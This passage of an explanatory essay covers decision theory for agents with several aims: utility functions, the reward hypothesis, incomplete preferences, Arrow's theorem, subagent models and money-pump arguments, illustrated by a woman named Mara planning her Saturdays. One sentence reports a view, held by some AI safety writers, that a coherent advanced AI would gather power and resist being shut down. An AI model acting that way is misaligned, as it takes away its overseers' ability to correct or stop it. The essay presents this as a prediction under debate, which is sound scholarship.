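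The same method removes inconsistencies. Suppose Mara picks the walk over the race, the race over lunch, and lunch over the walk. If the outcomes are just the walk, the race and lunch, no utility function fits her choices. But we could describe six outcomes, such as "the walk when she could have had the race" and "the walk when she could have had lunch". A utility function that assigns 1 to the three she picks and 0 to the three she turns down then fits her choices.

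Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, developed this argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He distinguishes preferences about states of the world from preferences about whole sequences of events. If an agent can have any preferences about sequences, then everything it does counts as consistent. Some behaviour is inconsistent for an agent that cares only about states, but an agent can care about more than that. A dancer, for example, cares about the steps and not just about where she ends up.

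In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace replies that an agent whose preferences conflict does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to change. An agent that already has some rough aims would probably come to pursue them more consistently rather than take up twitching. Grace can accept Shah's point that a utility function can describe the twitching robot, because her argument is about how an agent is likely to develop. But her argument depends on whether inconsistent agents do lose out, which is a separate dispute.

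We can avoid triviality by settling in advance what counts as a difference between outcomes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. By this definition, an outcome can include the fair toss, provided we have some evidence, apart from the choice we are trying to explain, that Mara cares about fairness.

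If we describe Mara's options only by her three scores, a utility function can make predictions that turn out false. Suppose she chooses the walk. Giving half the weight to her father's company and a quarter to each of the other aims would explain this. If her father then offers to come and watch the race, raising the race's score for his company from 0 to 3, its total becomes 9/4 + 3/2 + 8/4 = 5.75. This is now higher than the walk's total, so she should switch to the race. If she doesn't, these weights are wrong. If no weights fit all her choices, her objective was never a fixed weighted sum of the three scores.

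### A single reward for learning machines

Computer scientists have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can understand any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward over time. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and colleagues made the stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

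Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that one number (a "scalar") can't adequately represent them all. They point out that some of the best compromises, such as (4, 4), never get the highest weighted sum of rewards, whatever the weights. They add that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, in which even the smallest gain in one aim outweighs any gain in another.

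The first point is weaker than it looks, because an agent can combine its scores into one number without using a weighted sum. For example, its reward at the end of the day can be the product of the scores. The point about lexicographic orders is stronger, since they break continuity. If Mara put her father's safety before everything else, no chance of a better Saturday, however good, would make up for the slightest risk to him. Few people live like that, though, and Mara herself accepts the small risk of driving him to lunch.

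Vamplew and colleagues also observe that the brain's rate of exchange between food and water changes as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. This doesn't rule out a single reward either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but concedes that a theorist can include hunger in the description of the animal's situation and then use one fixed function for the value of food at each level of hunger.

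The better arguments for keeping the aims separate during training are practical, and they hold even if one number could represent the final trade-off. An agent that learns about safety and speed separately can adjust quickly if its owners decide that safety matters more, and it can report which one it sacrificed. An agent that has only ever received the combined score can't easily do either.

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the whole history. But the agent would need a complete memory to calculate this reward. Engineers usually want a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Roughly, it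 requires that putting the same experience at the start of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that doesn't depend on what the futures contain. They prove that a Markov reward represents an agent's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. David Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One example is a task in which the agent should act differently in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which. A man might want tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, or coffee and then tea, but never the same drink twice. Since tea then coffee must earn more than tea twice, coffee must earn more than tea in the afternoon. Since coffee then tea must earn more than coffee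 twice, tea must also earn more than coffee in the afternoon. A reward can meet both conditions only if it depends on what he drank in the morning.

Goals that limit an average can violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that an agent which maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit can reverse its preferences. They separately discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi would have this kind of goal if it had to be as punctual as possible while staying within its energy budget on average.

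| Route | Punctuality | Energy left in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −2 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |
| Very slow | 0 | 2 |

Given only the first two routes, the taxi must take the slow one, because the fast one exceeds the budget. Now suppose a coin toss will send it on the very slow route half the time. Taking the fast route the other half of the time keeps it within the budget on average and gives an average punctuality of 5, while taking the slow route gives only 2.5. The coin toss therefore switches the taxi's preference from the slow route to the fast one, which violates independence.

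A goal that protects whichever aim is doing worst has a similar effect. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and uses it to identify which multi-objective goals no single reward can express. One goal it considers is to maximize the lowest of the agent's average rewards. An agent with this goal is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because the lowest average is 0 in both. It prefers a coin toss between them, which gives averages of 5 and 5. Mara had the same preference about the theatre ticket, but here the preference is built into the goal.

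Researchers have since disputed the axioms more than the proofs. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts the result of Bowling and colleagues but points out that a single reward can only encode goals whose values are all comparable and measurable on one scale. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* disputes the independence axiom instead. It treats an animal's drives as minimum requirements and argues that a single reward can't capture them, more because they take this form than because there are several. But an animal that only needs enough food and enough water could receive a reward of 1 whenever it has both and 0 otherwise, which satisfies independence. As with the taxi, the problem arises when the requirement applies to an average or a probability, because whether one option is acceptable then depends on what else might have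 happened.

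## Several values without a common scale

To get one utility function for her Saturday, Mara has to settle on one set of weights. Counting her aims equally favours the race, while giving half the weight to time with her father favours the walk. She may think both weightings are reasonable and have no view about which is right. The completeness axiom rules out leaving the comparison open. Some philosophers and decision theorists would rather give up the axiom, and hold that an agent can be well organised without ranking everything she might do.

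### A small improvement that settles nothing

A person can lack a preference between two options in two ways. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) compares a choice between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If one pot gets another dollar, someone who wants money will take that pot, so she must have been indifferent between the two before. But someone who can't choose between the egg and the album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. She then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which means she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

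The test relies on transitivity. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, because she prefers it to the egg alone. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent.

Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Its best-known version is Joseph Raz's comparison of a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) trace a similar argument about preferences to Leonard Savage, who hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

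Raz's argument is about which career is better, whereas Thornley's is about what someone prefers. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that one thing is better than another when reason requires people to prefer it, and that two things are "on a par" when people may reasonably prefer either. A woman could then prefer the clarinet, and still prefer it after a small rise in lawyers' pay, while agreeing that a lawyer who prefers the law is just as reasonable. Her preferences would have no gap, even though neither career is better. To find out whether Mara's preferences have a gap, we have to ask what she would do if one of her options got slightly better.

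Regret is poor evidence of a gap in someone's preferences. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if she clearly prefers the vanilla. According to James Griffin, this is because what she gains doesn't replace what she loses. Mara could likewise miss her father's company and still be sure she wanted to run the race.

Raz thinks that some gaps in comparability are part of having certain relationships. If a stranger offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month, he will probably be indignant. Raz holds that being capable of companionship partly consists in refusing to compare it with money. He thinks that someone who takes the money has only chosen a different kind of life, so he doesn't hold that companionship is worth more than any sum, which would make taking the money contrary to reason. Chang objects that this makes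 comparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That is awkward for a theory of what is valuable, but an agent's preferences can easily depend on her relationships.

### Whether the ranking is only unknown or vague

Opponents of the argument think that there is a ranking after all. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes two such replies. One is that the legal career is better than the musical one, worse, or equally good, but people don't know which. The other is that "better" is vague and hard cases are borderline cases.

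Ignorance could plausibly explain why someone struggles to choose between careers, since nobody can foresee thirty years of legal practice. It is a less plausible explanation when the person knows both options well, as in Thornley's example of very different flavours of ice cream. Someone who has eaten chocolate and lemon ice cream all her life has little left to learn about either, yet a slightly larger scoop of lemon might not settle her choice.

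Vagueness is harder to rule out. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Counting their hairs or adding one more doesn't settle the question, much as adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle the comparison. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument can't distinguish a real failure of comparison from this indeterminacy. Broome goes further and argues that if "better" is vague, no option can be definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument depends on a controversial principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples. The vagueness view also has the advantage of simplicity, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

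Chang answers that an arbitrary decision can settle a borderline case of a vague word but not a hard choice. If people agree to call a man bald when he has fewer than 5,000 hairs, no question remains about whether he is bald. If they agree to call the legal career better, the clarinettist will still wonder which career to choose. This difference is real, but it may only show that "better" matters to people in a way that "bald" does not. If people used a vague word to decide how to live, settling its borderline cases arbitrarily would probably leave them with the same unease.

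Chang herself thinks the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. She thinks most philosophers have overlooked it, much as someone would overlook equality if they assumed that two things are comparable only if one is better than the other. Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang thinks one small step along the series can't change whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

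Chang acknowledges that her argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. She tries to show that it doesn't rely on vagueness, but critics dispute this. The dispute matters less than it might seem for an agent with several aims, because both sides agree that a small improvement to one option can leave the choice open, and this can be modeled in a way that doesn't depend on the reason.

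### A set of utility functions

In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped the completeness assumption from expected utility theory, so that an agent could face two options and neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. He showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a single utility function can still agree with every preference she has. But the function also assigns numbers to the options she has no preference between, so a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference.

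Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed this defect in 2004 by using a set of functions. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and proved that preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

*A* is at least as good as *B* for the agent if and only if the expected utility of *A* is at least that of *B* for every *u* in *U*.

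The agent prefers *A* to *B* if no function in the set ranks *B* higher and at least one ranks *A* higher. She is indifferent if *A* and *B* tie on every function. If one function ranks *A* higher and another ranks *B* higher, she has a gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

We can treat Mara's two sets of weights as two functions. The table also includes a better version of the walk, in which an extra sponsor raises its hospice score from 4 to 5.

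| Option | Equal weights | Half the weight on her father |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored race alone | 5.67 | 4.25 |
| Sponsored walk with her father | 5 | 5.25 |
| Walk with an extra sponsor | 5.33 | 5.5 |
| Lunch with her father | 3 | 4.5 |

Mara prefers the walk to lunch because the walk scores higher in both columns. She has a gap between the walk and the race, because the race wins with equal weights and the walk wins when her father counts for half. The extra sponsor raises the walk's score in both columns, so she prefers the new walk to the old one. But with equal weights the new walk still scores only 5.33 against the race's 5.67, so the gap remains, following the same pattern as the egg and the dollar. A large enough improvement would close the gap. If the walk's score for the hospice rose to 7, its total would be 6 in both columns and Mara would prefer it to the race.

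She can also think of herself as torn among all the sets of weights between these two, with her father's share anywhere from a third to a half. Her preferences would stay the same, because if both functions rank one option above another, so does any average of them.

Someone who thinks Mara's ranking is vague can use the same table, treating each column as one acceptable way to make "better" precise. The walk is then definitely better than lunch, but it is indeterminate whether the walk is better than the race. It matters in practice whether Mara lacks a ranking or just doesn't know it, because if she doesn't know it, she can average the columns. Suppose she thinks one of the two columns correctly describes what matters to her, and that each is equally likely to be the correct one. Averaging them gives the walk about 5.13 and the race about 4.96, so she can choose the walk. This assumes that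 the two columns measure value in the same units, which is reasonable here because both are averages of the same scores.

A simpler model would give each option a range of values and count one option as better only if its whole range is higher. The walk would run from 5 to 5.25 and the race from 4.25 to 5.67. These ranges overlap, so this model also leaves a gap in the ranking. But suppose the walk's score for the hospice rose only to 4.5. Its new range, about 5.17 to 5.38, would overlap with its old one, so the model would not rank the improved walk higher, even though Mara prefers the same walk with more money for the hospice. The set of functions does represent this preference, because every function gives the improved walk a higher value. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, also argues that ranges can't represent parity. She would not be satisfied with gaps either, since she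 thinks that parity is a positive attitude which a model with gaps leaves out.

### Choosing across a gap

Mara can rule out lunch because she prefers the walk, but her preferences are incomplete and don't rank the walk against the race. The economist Amartya Sen uses "optimising" for choosing an option that is at least as good as every other, and "maximising" for choosing one that no other option beats. Mara can't optimise, but she can maximise by choosing either the walk or the race. Raz thinks this is enough, because she has good reasons for whichever she chooses.

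Chang disagrees. She thinks a choice is justified only if the options stand in some positive relation, which parity would provide. When options are on a par, she adds, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason to choose it. If Mara commits herself to being the sort of daughter who goes on the walk, that commitment can guide her on later Saturdays. This is a good description of how people settle into careers and marriages. But Mara could commit herself to one of the outings in the same way even if the two were incomparable, so it isn't clear that she needs parity.

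Caspar Hare showed in 2010 that risk makes gaps harder to deal with. Suppose Mara can choose between two arrangements, and in each a coin toss will decide what she does.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With extra sponsors | Walk, hospice score 5 | Race, hospice score 9 |
| Without extra sponsors | Race, hospice score 8 | Walk, hospice score 4 |

However the coin lands, Mara has a gap between what the two arrangements give her, which suggests that she has no reason to prefer either. But both offer an even chance of the walk or the race, and the first always adds something for the hospice, so Hare thinks she should choose the first. The set of functions gives the same result, with the first arrangement averaging 5.67 against 5.33 with equal weights, and 5 against 4.75 when her father counts for half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not reached a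 consensus about this case. Hare's answer seems right as long as Mara has to choose before the toss, because at that point the extra sponsors are the only difference between her prospects.

Gaps in a person's preferences can also mislead an observer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a machine that learns what a person wants from her choices. Companies often train language models by showing someone two answers and asking which is better, without letting her reply that she can't compare them. If she can't, she may pick one today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices will then look irrational if the machine is built to assume she can compare any two options. Similarly, Mara might choose the race in May and the walk in June, and an observer would be wrong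 to infer that she had changed her mind.

### Putting the aims to a vote

If Mara can't compare the sizes of her gains and losses, she might rank the options separately for each aim and choose the one that comes first for most aims. On Saturday she would choose the race, which comes first for both exercise and the hospice, however much she would enjoy time with her father.

With other options, majority voting produces no winner. Suppose that next month she can do a sponsored swim alone, go on a long hike with her father, or run a cake sale where he helps for an hour.

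| Aim | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Swim | Hike | Cake sale |
| Time with her father | Hike | Cake sale | Swim |
| Money for the hospice | Cake sale | Swim | Hike |

The swim beats the hike on exercise and money. The hike beats the cake sale on exercise and her father's company. But the cake sale beats the swim on her father's company and money. The ranking on each aim is consistent, yet each option loses to another on two of the three aims. If Mara compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair she compares first. Starting with the swim and the hike leads to the cake sale, and starting with the hike and the cake sale leads to the swim.

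Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule escapes every problem of this kind. He was writing about voters, but the proof uses only their rankings, so it applies equally to criteria. Suppose Mara has at least three options and wants a rule that turns the rankings for her separate aims into one overall ranking. She might ask for four things:

- The rule works for any rankings and always gives a complete, transitive result.
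- If an option is better for every aim, it is better overall.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each aim ranks those two.
- No single aim decides every comparison on which it has a strict ranking.

Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all four. An aim that broke the last condition would be much like a dominant end, and Mara has no such end. The weighted sum avoids the theorem by using more information than rankings. It includes how much better the race is for exercise and how much worse it is for company, but this requires a rate of exchange between the two, which Mara lacked.

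Mara could instead accept an incomplete ranking and prefer one option to another only when it is at least as good for every aim and better for at least one. This rule never leads to circular preferences, but it is very cautious. None of her three Saturday outings passes this test against another, so she would leave every pair unranked and couldn't even rule out lunch. John Weymark showed in 1984 that this caution is hard to avoid. If the overall ranking may be incomplete but must be transitive, Arrow's other conditions imply that each aim in some group has a veto, so Mara can never prefer an option that is worse for any of those aims.

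### An agent modelled as a group

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth models a single agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The agent trades what it has for something else only if no subagent vetoes the trade. The committee as a whole has no utility function, because one member may veto trading A for B while another vetoes trading B for A.

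Suppose Mara's two sets of weights are the two members. If she has already signed up for the race, the member with equal weights will veto a switch to the walk. If she has already promised her father the walk, the other member will veto a switch to the race. If she is planning lunch, both will accept a switch to the walk. Her choice therefore depends on her existing plan as well as her preferences, and someone who saw only her choices might think her preferences had reversed. Bratman would recognise this pattern, in which Mara's plan settles a question that her preferences left open.

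If the committee's members were exercise, company and the hospice, each with a veto, Mara would be stuck with whatever she happened to plan first, because each of the other outings is worse for at least one aim. Sets of weights make better members, since each already allows some trade-offs. But to decide which sets of weights belong on the committee, Mara has to know at least roughly how much of one aim she would give up for another, which was part of the original problem.

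It also isn't obvious when a committee is one agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it will do. A corporation passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. Kulveit wants, but doesn't claim to have, a mathematical theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of thing, so that it could describe, for example, a company that gains power at the expense of its staff. He also observes that some people handle their conflicting motives with an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses most of them, whereas he tries to find arrangements that all his desires can trust.

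A reader's comment on Kulveit's dialogue suggests a stricter test, in which a decision shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails, or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each player's choice may make sense as a way to stay unpredictable to the other. But tossing can't be the single best choice for the pair, because some fixed combination of heads and tails would serve whatever the pair wanted at least as well. The test is clear, but it assumes that any real agent maximises expected utility. If an agent can reasonably prefer a coin toss to each of its outcomes, then a group can intend to toss a coin, and the test would wrongly rule that out.

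### Goals that bargain

Committees with vetoes protect whatever arrangement they start with, but people's goals change. To allow for this, *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) models an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and are aware of their situation. The agent also has a higher-level goal of systematising its goals, which means replacing them with fewer, simpler ones. This higher-level goal has to bargain with the others. Outside pressures can strengthen either side but don't determine the outcome.

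Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul to heaven, then learns enough to conclude that neither souls nor heaven exist. If he could never change his goal, he would have to keep working out what would please a god he no longer believes in. The sensible thing is to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps to avoiding torment in this life. But an agent also has reason not to revise its goals too freely, because its present goals will probably be poorly served if it stops having them. Ngo expects agents to end up somewhere in between. A goal that gained influence early may keep some of it, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

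This matters to Ngo because some AI researchers expect very intelligent systems to simplify their goals until they pursue one thing that is worthless to people. In his model, that happens only if the drive to systematise has an overwhelming bargaining advantage. He describes the proposal as speculative and vague, and acknowledges some difficulties: an AI system may have little control over how training changes it, there is no outside authority to enforce a bargain between its goals, and a later version of the system may regret what an earlier version agreed to. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones.

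The hardest part to accept is the idea that goals look after their own interests. When Mara's father takes up more of her weekends, it is Mara, not her interest in exercise, who notices and can decide to do something about it. Ngo defends the assumption on the grounds that people's inner conflicts are difficult to describe in any other way, and he thinks it fits broad outlooks better than narrow goals. A woman who is ambitious at work and devoted at home may well find that each outlook produces its own arguments. For smaller aims, "bargaining" is best taken as shorthand for a person considering what she would lose by neglecting each one.

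Ngo also worries that a coalition works badly if every subagent has a say in every decision, as organisations do when every department must approve everything. One remedy is to give each subagent its own area of decisions. Mara might keep weekday mornings for training and Sundays for her father, so she would rarely have to weigh one against the other.

### Whether a merger brings back the weights

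When aims or people combine, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the result should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo thinks this leaves too few possibilities. In an example he published in 2025, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every extra slice is worth the same to them. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the slightest advantage in giving it to one of them would decide the matter. It can never value a fair division for its own sake. This is partly due to the choice of example, since equal weights would lead to an equal split if each slice were worth less than the one before.

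Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, draws the more general conclusion that rational agents can violate the independence axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to toss a coin for the last cake. They prefer this to giving it to either of them outright because the toss is fairer, as in Diamond's example of the theatre ticket. Garrabrant thinks they may take into account what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, because that was part of their agreement. In his view, a rational agent should be able to commit to a value such as fairness through an agreement and then act on it, sometimes even if the agreement was only hypothetical.

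Critics reply that efficient bargains lead back to weighted sums. Suppose three options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) to Alice and Bob, who can also reach any average of these points by tossing coins. They should reject a result if another is better for one of them and no worse for the other, so they should choose from the outer edge of what they can reach. The set of reachable points is convex because it includes every average of its points. We can therefore draw a straight line through any point on its outer edge with no reachable point beyond the line, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. At (6, 6), we can use weights of one half each, which give a total of 6 against 5 for each of the other two options. A merged agent that maximises this sum will choose (6, 6) without a coin toss.

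The argument is correct, but it explains less when the edge is straight. If the third option were worth (4, 4), the best fair arrangement would be a coin toss between the first two, which is worth 5 to each. With equal weights, the toss is among the best choices, but it scores no higher than giving everything to Alice. The weights therefore don't explain why Alice and Bob would insist on tossing.

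The critics can add that fairness on each occasion may be wasteful over time. Suppose this week's cake is worth 10 to either person, and next week's is worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If they toss a coin for the cake each week, Alice can expect 15 in total and Bob 10. If Bob takes this week's cake and Alice takes next week's, she gets 20 and he still gets 10. They can find this arrangement only by considering both weeks together, as a single agent with fixed weights would.

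But Bob has to believe Alice when she says next week's cake is worth 20 to her, and she could be exaggerating. Alice has to trust Bob to let her have it after he has eaten his. Ngo answers the critics that real groups choose procedures that require less trust. If Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, she does best by cutting it into two pieces she values equally, and neither needs to know what the other wants. Countries accept some waste for the same reason when they divide power instead of trusting a single ruler to weigh everyone's interests.

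This is a strong reply for groups, and perhaps for an AI system if its parts pursue separate goals. It is weaker for one person, because Mara's aims are not agents who could lie to her about what they are worth. Her difficulty is more like waiting for next week's cake. She may run the race this Saturday on condition that she spends the next one with her father, and a suitable set of weights could describe that bargain. But when next Saturday comes, she will already have had her race and will still have to keep her side of the bargain.

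## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a single objective

A fixed set of weights can describe Mara's bargain with herself about this Saturday and the next, but she might manage just as well without one. Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that she can't do so reliably, because an agent whose preferences don't fit a single utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. This is a course of choices that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

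AI safety researchers have used this idea to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system's preferences fit a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed that a whole family of theorems points the same way. Their coherence argument runs roughly as follows:

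- An agent that we can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
- A sufficiently advanced AI system won't follow dominated strategies.
- So we will be able to describe such a system as maximising expected utility.

People who accept this often add that the system would tend to gather power and resources, and to resist anyone who tried to shut it down.

Gustafsson uses similar reasoning to argue that rationality requires following the axioms of expected utility theory. He thinks his argument works for every axiom except continuity, where it falls slightly short. His conclusion could be true even if no person or machine ever met those requirements. The AI researchers are making a prediction, so they also have to show that advanced systems would change their preferences in response to the threat of loss.

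### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, known in advance, that leads an agent with certain preferences into a dominated strategy. The best-known example comes from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
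| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he would give up $500 for a grander title. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. He starts with A. He pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

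This shouldn't happen to anyone who foresees it. If the candidate knows the whole series in advance, he can work out that swapping C for B would lead him back to A with less money. He prefers C to that outcome, so he pays $20 for C and stops. This is not a sure loss, because he paid for something he wanted more than A.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The candidate again starts with A, and the offers stop once he accepts one.

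| Offer | If he accepts | If he declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He keeps A but pays $20 | He hears offer 2 |
| 2 | He gets B | He hears offer 3 |
| 3 | He gets C | He keeps A |

He reasons backwards. At offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So at offer 2 he is really choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At offer 1 he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers, but he knows he would accept the last one.

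The philosopher Edward McClennen suggests that someone in this position could resolve in advance not to be exploited. The candidate might resolve to decline everything, but then he would have to keep A at the end when he could have C, which he prefers. He saves his $20 only by refusing to act on one of the three preferences in the cycle.

Gustafsson had earlier tried to do without a series of offers. If the candidate has to choose from all three contracts at once, there will be another that he prefers to whichever he takes. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that someone's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what he prefers among three. In an example he borrows from Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the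 mountains to stay at home would seem cowardly. If someone offers him all three, he can happily go to Rome. Levy is right about Maurice, but his reply doesn't help the candidate with the rearranged offers, which only require him to compare two contracts at a time.

Deans like this are rare. Levy quotes David Lewis's remark about the parallel argument for bets that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Lewis thought the possibility of a sure loss matters because it reveals contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Gustafsson agrees that the likelihood of the trades is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. But that likelihood matters a great deal for the AI researchers' prediction, because a system that never meets such a dean has no losses to learn from, and its designers may never notice the cycle.

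### What the theorems show

Cyclic preferences expose an agent to sure losses, but avoiding cycles does not guarantee that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Mara's preferences have no cycles, but she has no preference between the walk and the race, and is not indifferent between them either. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI cite and found none that shows an agent without a single objective is liable to follow dominated strategies.

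| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | They don't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
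| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro had given his own argument that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Thornley objects that Omohundro ignores completeness, and so mistakes preferences without cycles for a full ranking of the options.

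One critic answered Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If nobody can profit by moving it through a series of situations and back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepts this, but the theorem rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, because an agent that can price every move has no gaps in its preferences. The critic added that people rarely list every assumption when they state a theorem in plain English. Omitting an assumption is reasonable when nobody doubts it, but this one should be stated, because completeness is exactly what separates an agent with one overall objective from an agent like Mara.

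Gustafsson's money pumps don't fill this gap by themselves either. They depend on substantive claims about how a rational agent makes a series of choices, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. His case therefore depends heavily on whether he can construct a money pump for completeness.

### Two swaps that nothing forces

Suppose Mara has signed up for the walk, which scores (5, 6, 4) for exercise, time with her father and money for the hospice. The organiser says she can swap it for the race, which scores (9, 0, 8). If she does, she can swap back later, but by then a sponsor will have dropped out, so the walk will score only (5, 6, 3). Here are the totals for her two sets of weights.

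| Option | Equal weights | Half the weight on her father |
|---|---|---|
| Original walk (5, 6, 4) | 5 | 5.25 |
| Race (9, 0, 8) | 5.67 | 4.25 |
| Poorer walk (5, 6, 3) | 4.67 | 5 |

The race is better than either walk in the first column and worse in the second, so Mara has no preference against either swap. If she makes both, she ends up with a walk that is worse than the one she had and better in no respect.

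But nothing forces her to do this. The candidate's preferences required him to pay the dean, whereas Mara's also allow her to keep the original walk, or to swap once and run the race. She therefore doesn't face a sure loss that would guarantee the organiser a profit.

Gustafsson argues that she would still have made a mistake by swapping twice. He assumes that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second swap can't be irrational, he thinks, because by then the original walk is no longer available and she has no preference between the race and the poorer walk. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. The first swap must therefore be the mistake. And since its rationality can't depend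 on what she will do later, it would have been a mistake even if she had gone on to run the race.

Tenenbaum would deny the opening assumption. On his view, a person can waste a year without being at fault in any single week, so Mara could be irrational over two swaps without either swap being irrational.

If Gustafsson is right, Mara can avoid the loss by refusing to go on to a later choice that might leave her worse off than she could be now, unless it might also lead to something she prefers. But he then describes a series of offers in which this caution makes her lose a sponsor. As before, the series ends when she accepts an offer.

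| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk, hospice score 3 | She hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Walk, hospice score 2 | She hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Race, hospice score 8 | She hears offer 4 |
| 4 | Race, hospice score 7 | She keeps the original walk, hospice score 4 |

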